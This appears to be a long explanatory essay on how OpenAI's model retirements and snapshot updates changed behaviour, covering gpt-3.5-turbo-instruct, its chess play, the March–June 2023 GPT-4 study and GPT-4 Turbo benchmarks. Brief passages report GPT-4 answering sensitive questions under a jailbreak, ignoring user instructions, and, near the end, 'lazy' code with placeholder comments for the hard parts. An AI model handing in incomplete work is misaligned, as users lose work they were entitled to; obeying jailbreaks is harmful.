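The official successor to text-davinci-003 was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, not the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI generally recommended chat models, but it acknowledged that they still had gaps, including the lack of log probabilities and the "chattiness" of their answers, and said it was working on both. A customer whose software needed an answer with no added text had good reason to prefer another completion model.

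OpenAI gave six months' notice before shutting down text-davinci-003, but the replacement wasn't available yet. The company promised it "in the coming weeks" and released it on 18 September, which left about fifteen weeks to compare the two models before the shutdown.

Customers who had fine-tuned an old model on their own data had to repeat the fine-tuning on a new one. OpenAI conceded that this would be "challenging" and offered them support and early access to fine-tuning for newer models. According to its record of past retirements, OpenAI stopped new fine-tuning on the replacement models babbage-002 and davinci-002 in October 2024, less than ten months after the old models closed, though existing fine-tuned models kept working.

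The retirement date also depended on the seller. Microsoft, which offered OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, let existing customers there use text-davinci-003 until 5 July 2024, six months after OpenAI closed it, but did not admit new users during that time (keijik, 2023, *Announcing Updates to Azure OpenAI Service Models*).

### Different models under the names davinci and curie

The automatic moves in OpenAI's plan affected ada, babbage, curie and davinci, the original GPT-3 models, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. OpenAI said that from 4 January 2024, applications using these "stable model names" would "automatically be upgraded", so a request for davinci would go to davinci-002. The names in effect became aliases for models that OpenAI had trained separately.

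OpenAI had announced this change half a year ahead, but developers could still miss it. After the shutdown, an application that requested text-davinci-003 would fail and need fixing, whereas one that requested davinci would keep receiving text, so a developer who had missed the announcement would have no error message to investigate.

It is hard to find out whether the new base models were as good as the ones they replaced. Microsoft's *davinci-002* page describes the model as "smaller" and "faster" and as a replacement for both curie and davinci, but doesn't make clear which of them it is smaller than. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page also calls it a replacement for both and gives no scores. Zheng and colleagues tested davinci but not davinci-002.

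*Tell, don't show* (2023), which studied whether plain statements of fact in fine-tuning data change how a model generalises, provides one direct comparison of davinci and davinci-002. The researchers repeated part of the work on davinci-002 after learning that OpenAI planned to retire davinci. Over four runs of each model, the average effect was 0.69 ± 0.24 for davinci and 0.46 ± 0.39 for davinci-002. They concluded that the two models were qualitatively similar, which seems fair, but ranges that wide could hide a large difference. The experiment also measured only how the models responded to one kind of training, not whether davinci-002 was better or worse at summarising a report or answering a question. The word "upgraded" may have been accurate for most customers, but no published test seems to confirm it.

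### How far gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was a drop-in replacement

There is much better evidence about text-davinci-003's successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Zheng and colleagues tested it as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct-0914, and it did better than text-davinci-003 on 21 of their 24 benchmarks. It made large gains on HellaSwag (from 60.4 to 82.8), GSM8K (from 59.4 to 75.8), and MATH (from 15.6 to 32.2). It also avoided Turbo's steep fall on DROP.

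The three losses were on WinoGrande (70.6 to 68.0), BBH (69.0 to 66.8) and RealToxicityPrompts, where the toxicity score rose from 9.6 to 12.9. If differences under three points count as ties, as before, the instruct model was ahead on seventeen, tied on six and behind only on toxicity. The higher toxicity score would matter to a company that showed the model's text directly to the public. The instruct model was also cheaper, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, compared with $20 per million for text-davinci-003.

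By these measures the instruct model was a better successor than gpt-3.5-turbo, but some software stopped working when developers changed the model name. In a September 2023 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes trying the instruct model within hours of its release. The request used a setting called "suffix", which gives the model the text after a gap as well as the text before it. The developer put "1 2 3 4" before the gap and "7 8 9 10" after it. Text-davinci-003 accepted the request but filled the gap badly, writing 5 and 6 and then continuing through the numbers that were already there. The instruct model returned an error because it did not support the setting, though the same request worked without the suffix.

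The two models also split text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI's GPT 3.5 Instruct Model Announcement*, Durner first called the new model a drop-in replacement, then added a correction because of this difference. A 200-token limit allows a slightly different number of words with each model, and software that blocks tokens by ID number would block the wrong ones with the new model.

The mismatch was worse for Codex users. Azure and OpenAI both listed *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* as the successor to code-davinci-002, but OpenAI's page for the model gives a context window of 4,096 tokens, about half of what Codex customers were used to. A developer with a 5,000-token prompt could not use it. Under Microsoft's announcement, one Azure customer asked what the real replacement for Codex would be, since the new model lacked some of Codex's capabilities.

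This is all consistent with the benchmark results. Every question in such a test fits within the model's window, and the tester writes the program that sends the questions, so an unsupported setting never comes up. A customer's existing software, however, can break on a single rejected request. As with Turbo, a higher average can also include losses on some questions. The instruct model's MMLU score was about six points higher than text-davinci-003's, but twelve questions in a hundred could have gone from wrong to right while six went from right to wrong. A customer whose work resembled those six would see a real decline.

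OpenAI described the model as "a drop-in replacement in the Completions API". Read narrowly, this claim covers the interface and not the quality of every answer, and the suffix error shows that it was not quite true even of the interface. The email announcing the release in September called the model simply "a replacement" and said that OpenAI had trained it similarly to the earlier instruct models. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new language model InstructGPT-3.5* noted at the time that the company did not elaborate.

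### The completion model that could play chess

On the day of the release, Grant Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess at a rating of about 1800 Elo. In the Elo system, the score that a player rated $R_A$ can expect against one rated $R_B$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 1800 should therefore score about 24% against one rated 2000. The model beat the chess program Stockfish at a level that Slatton put at 1700, and lost to it at 2000. Slatton had earlier tried GPT-4, with descriptions of the board and requests for step-by-step reasoning, and it had lost badly to a program that looked only one move ahead.

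Chess players record games in a text format called PGN, which starts with the players' names and ratings and then lists the moves. Slatton gave the model the beginning of such a record, as if from a game between grandmasters, and had it write the next move. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, used the same method to connect the model to a chess website, where it played thousands of moves without making an illegal one. Many of those moves were in positions that had never appeared online.

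Unlike an ordinary chess program, though, the model seems to have relied on the text looking like a real game. Carlini gave it puzzles in two versions, with the same position but a different list of earlier moves. It did only half as well when the earlier moves were legal but absurd.

Mathieu Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* tested the claims on a larger scale. In 439 games against Stockfish, the instruct model played at about 1750 Elo, and 70 games (16%) ended with output that Acher's program counted as an illegal move. In 53 of these, the model wrote all or part of "1-0", the notation for a win by White. It was almost always playing Black, and Stockfish's analysis usually showed that the position was lost, so this could be called resigning. In six more, the limit of five or six tokens per move cut off a pawn promotion before the model could name the new piece. In another five, the model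 had started to write a comment. The remaining six games ended because the model tried to make an ordinary move that the rules did not allow.

Text-davinci-003 played chess far worse than its replacement in the same test. It made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, even against an opponent that moved at random, and no game lasted more than 20 moves.

Acher also found GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo much more brittle than the instruct model, and took this as the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a GPT model worse at a well-defined problem. The experiment could not quite establish that, because the prompt format changed along with the model and either could have caused the difference. The chat models tended to respond to a bare game record with explanations instead of moves, so Acher sent them the moves as a series of separate messages, with an instruction to play like a grandmaster.

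Later work suggests that the chat format caused much of the decline in chess performance. *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo to play chess with two layouts of the same information. The model played much better when it saw the whole game in a single block of text than when the moves alternated between the user's messages and its own. In November 2024, a blogger called Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the instruct model through prompting alone. According to Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, the two changes that helped most were putting three solved examples in the prompt and having GPT-4o repeat the entire list of moves before adding a new one. The repetition recreated something like the original game record inside the chat.

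GPT-4o could therefore play reasonable chess, but the usual way of prompting it hid this. In the terms used for the other cases, most of the apparent loss was one of behaviour. But text-davinci-003's results show that a completion format was not enough on its own. The training data presumably mattered too. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, limited to games between players rated 1800 or higher, but nobody outside the company knows what data the instruct model was trained on. *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* reports that the completion and chat versions of other companies' models differed much less. The most likely explanation is that a model must be trained on a great many games, and that a chat format then makes this knowledge harder to access.

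*chessbench-llm-failures* (2026) found that some current models, playing unaided, still lost track of the pieces a few dozen moves into a game.

### What nobody can test any more

Zheng and colleagues called their work "time-sensitive" because OpenAI had already scheduled the old models for shutdown. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024 and set 13 September 2024 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, so neither model in the best-documented comparison is still available. Researchers will probably never answer several questions about that comparison. For example, no one can test whether a third style of prompt would have let Turbo catch up on Coin Flip, because that would require new answers. But if Zheng's team kept the models' answers to DROP, someone could still mark them by hand and count how many were correct but wordy.

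In September 2025 OpenAI scheduled the replacements, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002, to shut down too, on 28 September 2026. By November they were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. Studies that relied on them have the same problem as the Codex papers of 2023. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), for example, used davinci-002 as its main example of a model without preference training. Newer base models were a poor substitute because they might have learned from text written by other language models. The study also tried the base version of Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, but that model did not produce usable Czech text.

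Researchers usually propose downloadable models as the remedy, because no company can withdraw a copy that someone else has saved. AI Snake Oil recommended them after the Codex shutdown. Two weeks later, the researcher Anna Rogers went further and proposed that nobody should have to compare new work against a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible. Willison (2023) quotes this rule in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. Using open models protects the scientific record, but it doesn't help people who want to know about the models that most customers use. For those models, the best available protection is to save the prompts, settings and full answers while the model is still running.

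The record of OpenAI's recommendations is incomplete. An older copy of its retirement page lists GPT-4o as the replacement for code-davinci-002, with a shutdown date in March 2023. GPT-4o did not exist until 2024, and OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo in its email at the time, so it must have revised the entry later. The November 2026 version of the page leaves out all past retirements.

Notice periods have improved since Codex. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for image models and specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. Its own list of notice and shutdown dates doesn't always match the policy. For GPT-4.1, it gives a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, only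 three months later, with no reason given. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

Even when customers get a longer notice period, the suggested replacement may close soon afterwards. OpenAI had suggested gpt-5-mini or gpt-4.1-mini to customers of the instruct model, but these are due to close on 11 December 2026 and 14 January 2027 respectively. Anyone who stayed with the instruct model until its last day and then followed that advice has to move again within four months. Each move also means repeating the side-by-side tests that OpenAI recommends, which should cover speed and cost as well as the answers.

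## GPT-4 between March and June 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and first updated it three months later. Its 13 June announcement, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), described the new snapshot, gpt-4-0613, as "updated and improved". OpenAI released a new GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot at the same time. The main new feature was function calling, in which a developer describes a program's functions, such as one that sends an email, and the model replies with the function to call and the values to put into it. OpenAI planned to move the aliases gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo to the new snapshots automatically on 27 June, but developers could still request the old models by name, as gpt-4-0314 or gpt-3.5-turbo-0301.

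By July many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, denied it on 13 July in a tweet that The Decoder's *OpenAI* quotes: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." He guessed that people who use a model heavily start to notice faults they had missed before. Within a week, three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley published a paper that seemed to prove the users right.

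### The seven tasks

In Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the researchers sent identical prompts to the March and June snapshots of both models. They set the temperature to 0.1, to keep randomness low, and wrote no system prompt. The first version of the paper covered four tasks. The revised version covers seven, with two kinds of mathematics problem, and these are its results:

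| Task | What the percentage counts | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 questions) | Correct answers | 84.0 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500) | Correct answers | 83.6 → 35.2 | 30.6 → 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Questions answered | 97.6 → 22.1 | Up about 2 points |
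| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches (7,405) | Exact matches | 1.2 → 37.8 | Down about 9 points |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code that runs as written and passes | 52 → 10 | 22 → 2 |
| US medical licensing exam (340) | Correct answers | 86.6 → about 82 | Down about 1 point |
| Visual puzzles written as grids of numbers (467) | Exact matches | Up about 2 points, to 27.4 | Up about 2 points, to 12.2 |

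One model often improved on a task where the other got worse, and some of the declines were probably intentional. OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, and when sensitive questions were combined with a popular jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around safety training), the June snapshot answered 31% of them, down from 78% in March. On the opinion survey, it tended to reply that it had no personal opinions, which is inconvenient for someone studying the opinions models express but isn't a mistake.

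GPT-4's largest gain was on the Wikipedia task, but its March score of 1.2% is a poor measure of what the model could find out. The task ran through LangChain, a popular toolkit for building software on language models, which requires each reply to be in a fixed format. In one example, the March snapshot found that two politicians were both Democrats, but its reply broke the format and LangChain returned an error.

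On the medical exam, GPT-4 answered about 14 fewer of the 340 questions correctly in June than in March. 12.2% of its answers changed, with some changes correcting earlier mistakes and others introducing new ones.

### Five hundred primes

The prime-number test made headlines. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the 500 questions correctly in March and 2.4% in June, figures that Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeats. Every number in the test was prime. A typical prompt asked whether 17077 is a prime number and told the model to think step by step and finish with "[Yes]" or "[No]".

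A model that can't test whether numbers are prime and always answers "prime" would score 100% on 500 primes and 0% on 500 composite numbers (those divisible by a smaller number other than 1). If an update made it always answer "composite", its score on the primes would drop to 0%, even though it was guessing both before and after the update. A test made up only of primes can't distinguish that switch from a real loss of ability.

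Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that the test had used only prime numbers. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's March snapshot almost always answered "prime" to these too, and its June snapshot almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched from "composite" to "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task.

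Chen and colleagues' revised test has 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's March snapshot got 97.6% of the primes and 70.4% of the composites right. The June snapshot got 2.4% and 99.8%. If a fraction *q* of the questions concern primes, the overall score is

$$A = q\,a_{\text{prime}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{composite}}$$

where the two *a*'s are the scores on each kind of number. The mix of questions then decides which snapshot looks better:

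| Share of primes in the test | March | June | Always answering "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the first version | 97.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 50%, as in the revised version | 84.0 | 51.1 | 50 |
| 11%, as in numbers picked at random from 1,000 to 20,000 | 73.4 | 89.1 | 89 |
| 0% | 70.4 | 99.8 | 100 |

On randomly picked numbers, the June snapshot would have scored 16 points higher than the March snapshot, because most numbers are composite and the June snapshot answered "composite" nearly every time.

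An even mix of primes and composites is the fairest of these tests, because giving the same answer every time scores only 50%. The June snapshot still did barely better than chance. The March snapshot's 84% can't come from guessing alone, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it guessed "prime" for nearly everything.

The choice of composite numbers explains most of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues chose their composites at random, and about 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A model that checked only the last digit and otherwise answered "prime" would score 83.7% on the revised test, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in March. The paper's examples also fit this explanation. The March snapshot correctly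 identified 16450 and 9175 as composite but called 4323 prime, although it is divisible by 3.

When asked whether 19997 is prime, the March snapshot of GPT-4 listed every prime up to 139 and then stated that none of them divided the number. Chen and colleagues considered this sound reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor considered it a pretence of checking. But when Chen and colleagues asked the same question again, the model wrote out the result of each division, which comes close to what Narayanan and Kapoor said would count as clear evidence of reasoning.

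The revised result still shows a change, though a smaller and less dramatic one than the headlines suggested. In March, GPT-4 followed the instruction to think step by step, which raised its score from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it did not follow the instruction. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, about the length of "[No]", and it scored 51% with or without the instruction.

Chen and colleagues' other mathematics test is harder to dismiss. It asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval, so the model could not default to yes or no. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Thirteen is happy, because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. The March snapshot scored 27.0% when it answered directly and 83.6% when told to work step by step, a gap that is hard to explain unless writing out the steps helped it reach the right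 answer. Given the same step-by-step instruction, the June snapshot scored 35.2%. Its replies averaged 10 characters, and most gave the answer as one.

### Code in the wrong wrapping

The code test used 50 recent problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Chen and colleagues told the models to write only code and sent each reply, unedited, to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% to 10%.

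In the paper's example, the March and June programs are almost the same, but the June snapshot put three backticks and the word "python" before the code and three more backticks after it. In a chat window, these marks make the code appear in a box. Python can't run them, so the judge rejected the whole reply.

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that in the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues had checked only whether the code ran as written, not whether it was correct. For the revised version, Chen's team removed everything that wasn't code and submitted the programs again.

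| Pass rate (%) | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as written | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| After removing text that isn't code | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |

Removing the wrapping turned a fall of 42 points into a rise of 18. That rise is nine problems out of 50, so some of it could be chance. Zheng and colleagues found almost no difference between the two GPT-4 snapshots on HumanEval, a larger set of programming problems, with scores of 66.3 and 66.4.

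Even so, the June snapshot broke an explicit instruction. A developer whose software ran the model's code directly would have seen most of it fail from 27 June and needed to add a line or two to strip the marks.

### Was any ability lost?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the paper contained no evidence of lost capability. They wrote that a model gets its capabilities in pretraining, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat, whereas companies fine-tune regularly, which mostly changes behaviour. They therefore expected behaviour to vary a lot between snapshots while capabilities stayed about the same, and said everything in the first version of the paper was consistent with this. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that users now needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability.

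The critics are right about the paper, but their general premise is weaker. By their own account, fine-tuning can suppress a capability as well as bring one out, and if no prompt brings it back, the customer has lost it. No one outside OpenAI knew how the company had made the June snapshot. Chen and colleagues tried their mathematics prompts with and without the step-by-step instruction, but they don't report trying firmer wording that might have got the June model to show its work.

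Broader tests are a better guide to how much GPT-4 changed. Zheng and colleagues ran both snapshots on the same 24 benchmarks they had used for the older models, and the scores were within three points of each other on 21 of them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, both scored 92.1 when the prompt included worked examples. With no examples and only a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, the June snapshot scored 83.9. The March snapshot scored only 45.7 when it gave answers without reasoning, so the June snapshot was almost certainly writing out its steps. The June snapshot could therefore still reason at length, but it usually didn't when a prompt about primes asked for a bracketed yes or no.

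### The seesaw

Zheng and colleagues found some large changes between the March and June snapshots. Some scores rose while a few others clearly fell, a pattern they call a "seesaw phenomenon".

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March → June | GPT-4, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 53.9 → 80.0 | 66.3 → 66.4 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 82.3 → 98.0 | 85.5 → 85.7 |
| DROP (questions on a passage) | 39.1 → 53.4 | 78.9 → 74.4 |
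| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 67.8 → 68.2 | 78.6 → 87.8 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | 65.8 → 55.3 | 86.7 → 87.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 33.4 → 20.4 | 38.6 → 35.7 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 78.2 → 76.3 | 92.1 → 92.1 |
| MGSM (word problems in ten other languages) | 53.5 → 53.7 | 82.2 → 68.7 |

The MATH scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo come from the paper's main table. The paper's text gives different figures, a fall from 32.0 to 15.0, without explanation, but the score drops steeply in both.

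Most of the public argument was about GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's benchmark scores changed much more. If differences under three points count as ties, the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than the March version on six benchmarks, worse on four and tied on fourteen. The June version of GPT-4 did better on one, worse on two and tied on twenty-one.

GPT-4's fall on MGSM is the most puzzling of these results. The questions are translations of GSM8K problems, and GPT-4's score in English didn't change, so it can't have become worse at the arithmetic. It didn't become worse at other languages in general either, since its scores on two sets of Chinese exam questions and on factual questions in 11 languages didn't change. The June snapshot may have phrased its answers in a way that the marking program missed in some languages, or it may have reasoned less well in them, and someone would have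 to read the replies to find out.

There is also some reason to doubt GPT-3.5 Turbo's coding gains. It scored 98.0 on MBPP with one attempt per problem, which is higher than the March snapshot's 95.3 with 80 attempts and 12 points above GPT-4. OpenAI's newer training data may have included the problems or very similar ones. Chen and colleagues chose recent LeetCode problems partly to avoid this. On those, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 46% to 48% after they removed the extra text, though 50 easy problems are too few to settle the question.

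The two papers also disagree about mathematics. GPT-3.5 Turbo became much better at identifying primes between March and June in Chen and colleagues' tests. In the other paper, its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell sharply over the same period. Both results can be true because the tasks and prompts differed, and neither result describes mathematical ability in general.

### Prompts that stopped working

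The distinction between capability and behaviour may not be much help to someone with a working product. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that people learn how to prompt a model and then have to write prompts differently when it changes. Vishal Misra, also at Columbia, had built data interfaces on GPT and said that after such a change "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving."

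Narayanan and Kapoor write that capability loss and behaviour change can affect users in very similar ways, and that it is "little comfort" to learn that an ability still exists if one needs a new prompt to reach it. Finding a prompt that works reliably takes a lot of trial and error, and an update can waste all of that work. This is a real loss even if the model keeps all its earlier abilities. The main difference for the customer is that more work on the prompt may fix a behaviour change but can't restore a lost capability.

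How much work a replacement creates for developers depends on how the new model fails. Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, so they tested simple ones. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, its success rate fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June snapshot still used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the word, which a developer could fix in a minute. In another test, the model did disregard what the user wanted. Told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

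The June snapshot also had trouble with combined instructions. It was about as good as its predecessor at adding a comma to each word or at removing quotation marks, but its accuracy fell by 24 points when it had to do both. OpenAI had advertised the June models as "more steerable", and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it linked this to the system message. Chen and colleagues left the system message at its default and put all their instructions in the user's message, so their results don't show whether the same instructions would have worked better in the system message.

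Ordinary users also seem to have liked the older GPT-4 a little more. *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023), a post from LMSYS, which runs the voting site, separated the votes for the two snapshots and gave the March one a rating of 1201 and the June one 1152. On the Elo scale, a 49-point gap means the March snapshot would be expected to score about 57% against the June one. The size of the difference surprised LMSYS. Voters didn't know which model had written an answer, so Welinder's theory that heavy users notice more faults can't easily explain it. The ratings don't show what people disliked about the June snapshot, though, and shorter answers or more refusals could have been enough to lower its rating.

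OpenAI changed its position within a week of Welinder's denial. On 20 July, the day after Fortune (2023) covered the paper, the company added a note to its June announcement. OpenAI wrote that most measures had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", which was why it let developers stay on a dated snapshot. It also promised to keep the March snapshots available until at least 13 June 2024, nine months longer than it had previously told developers, which gave them time to rewrite their prompts. James Zou, one of the paper's three authors, told Fortune that the paper's main message was that such changes "do happen" and that people should monitor models continuously. His co-author Matei Zaharia confirmed that they weren't accusing OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse on purpose.

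### The model in the app

Many of the complaints that summer came from people who used ChatGPT in a browser, and The Decoder noted that these users often described a difference between the app and the API. Chen and colleagues tested only the API snapshots. OpenAI could change the model in the app at any time, so the study's results can't confirm or refute those complaints.

In September 2023, Zheng and colleagues directly compared GPT-4 in the app with gpt-4-0613, the API version, on six benchmarks. The app version scored slightly lower on five, including general knowledge (80.0 against 82.7 on MMLU) and math word problems (79.8 against 83.9 on GSM8K). It scored much higher on HumanEval, a coding test, at 84.8 against 66.4. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern on HumanEval, scoring 69.6 in the app and 80.0 through the API.

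Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT also changed before June. In March, Tu, Li and colleagues repeated another group's January tests of it with the same prompts (*ChatLog*, 2023). Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 71.4% to 78.0%, while the score on SQuAD, which asks for short answers from a passage, fell from 69.2 to 58.1. The January tests must have used the web version, because OpenAI didn't offer the model through its API until March. Tu and colleagues used the API alias gpt-3.5-turbo, so their comparison mixes any change in the model over those two months with differences between the web version and the API.

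## GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro: upgrades with lower scores on some tests

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 as a preview named gpt-4-1106-preview. It cost a third as much as GPT-4 for input and half as much for output, and a single prompt could hold more than 300 pages of text. OpenAI called the model "more capable" than GPT-4 and said it did better than earlier models at tasks that need careful attention to instructions, such as always answering in XML, a format for structured data. OpenAI gave no scores to support either claim. By late January 2024, over 70% of requests from GPT-4 API customers went to GPT-4 Turbo, according to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024).

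### GPT-4 Turbo and the June version of GPT-4

Zheng and colleagues ran the new snapshot, which OpenAI called more capable, on their 24 benchmarks. It scored better than gpt-4-0613, the June snapshot, on 7 and worse on 17. If differences under three points count as ties, it was ahead on 1, behind on 11 and tied on 12.

OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of tests and results, gives a second set of scores for the same snapshot. It covers five of the same benchmarks with different prompts. The table shows both sets of scores for some of the benchmarks.

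| Benchmark | GPT-4, June (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo (Zheng and colleagues) | Change | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 66.4 | 84.6 | +18.2 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 92.1 | 89.8 | −2.3 | – |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.3 | 78.3 | −3.0 | 84.7 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 84.6 | 79.8 | −4.8 | – |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 87.8 | 79.9 | −7.9 | – |
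| AGIEval, English (human exams) | 56.7 | 48.2 | −8.5 | – |
| MATH (competition problems) | 35.7 | 25.3 | −10.4 | 64.3 |
| MGSM (word problems in ten other languages) | 68.7 | 56.1 | −12.6 | 87.1 |
| DROP (questions on a passage) | 74.4 | 45.3 | −29.1 | 83.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 45.3 on DROP when Zheng and colleagues tested it and 83.2 when OpenAI did. Both put three solved examples in the prompt and used the F1 score, so differences in the rest of the prompt and in how the answer was extracted must explain most of the gap. The gap is 39 points on MATH and 31 on MGSM. On HumanEval, which is scored by running the model's code rather than extracting an answer from text, the two scores are within a point of each other.

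GPT-4 Turbo, then, had probably not become much worse at reading or arithmetic. But OpenAI published no scores for gpt-4-0613 in that table, so it doesn't allow a direct comparison of the two models. With OpenAI's prompts, gpt-4-0613 might also have scored much higher.

OpenAI describes few-shot prompts as carryovers from testing base models and models that followed instructions less well, and it prefers short instructions without examples. People generally did prompt GPT-4 Turbo that way in a chat window, but plenty of software from 2022 and 2023 still sent few-shot prompts. Customers with such software were in much the same position as Zheng and colleagues.

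Liang and colleagues also found GPT-4 Turbo behind GPT-4, and they blamed a single cause: it "doesn't follow instructions as well". Their benchmark, HELM Lite, ranks models by mean win rate. With *S* tests and *M* models, the win rate of model *m* is

$$W_m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\text{number of models that } m \text{ beats on test } s}{M-1}$$

A model gets the same credit for beating another by half a point as by thirty. If several strong models have nearly equal scores on a test, one of them can drop several places because a handful of its correct answers were in the wrong format. GPT-4 Turbo's lower rank is therefore a poor measure of how much worse its answers were. It had the best score of about 30 models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, so it had lost little, if any, of its medical knowledge.

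Liang and colleagues' explanation and OpenAI's claim about instructions probably concern different things, though they seem to contradict each other. OpenAI's example was a format that the user names explicitly. HELM Lite's prompts for chat models contained several solved examples and instructed the model to work out the pattern from them. A model could easily get better at obeying "always respond in XML" and worse at inferring from five examples that the answer should be two words long.

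### The GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot that never became the default

OpenAI released a new GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, on the same day. The company reported a 38% improvement in internal tests of how well the model followed formats such as JSON and XML, and it planned to point the alias gpt-3.5-turbo to the snapshot on 11 December.

This snapshot did even worse in Zheng and colleagues' tests than GPT-4 Turbo. It scored lower than the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22 of the 24 benchmarks, by three points or more on 14 of them. It gained less than a point on the other two, MATH and MGSM.

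| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 68.1 | 35.2 |
| DROP | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 98.0 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval | 80.0 | 61.4 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 79.4 | 60.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.3 | 73.8 |
| MGSM | 53.7 | 54.3 |

The November snapshot's BBH score can't be a fair measure of its reasoning. It is lower than the 39.1 that Zheng and colleagues measured for davinci, the original GPT-3 model, yet the snapshot solved 74% of the GSM8K word problems and davinci solved only 12%. Either something went badly wrong in how the snapshot answered BBH questions, or the marking program failed to find its answers.

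The coding scores are less clear. Aider is an open-source tool for editing code by chatting with a language model. Its developer, Paul Gauthier, tests new models on 133 Python exercises, giving them a second try after they see which tests failed. In Aider's *Code editing benchmarks for OpenAI’s “1106” models*, the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did no worse than the June version. It solved 42% on the first try, about the same as the June version, and 56% after the second, compared with 50% for June. The June version did worse than the March one on the first try, although its HumanEval score was 26 points higher, which is another reason to distrust the June version's very high scores on HumanEval and MBPP.

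OpenAI called off the December move, deleted the sentence about it from the announcement and added a note that the upgrade "will no longer be happening". It gave no reason, and it is not known whether OpenAI had seen the same drops as Zheng and colleagues. In January 2024 it announced that the alias would go straight from the June snapshot to a newer one, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which it promised would be more accurate at responding in requested formats. Customers who used the alias therefore never received the November version.

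### "Laziness"

GPT-4 Turbo did well in Aider's tests at first. It solved 53% of the exercises on the first try, compared with 46–47% for earlier GPT-4 models. After a second try, it had solved about 65%, roughly the same as the earlier models. It was also at least twice as fast.

The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5* reports that in November and December 2023 some developers accused ChatGPT with GPT-4 of becoming lazy, because it wrote incomplete code. It would outline a function and leave a comment such as "implement method here" in place of the difficult part.

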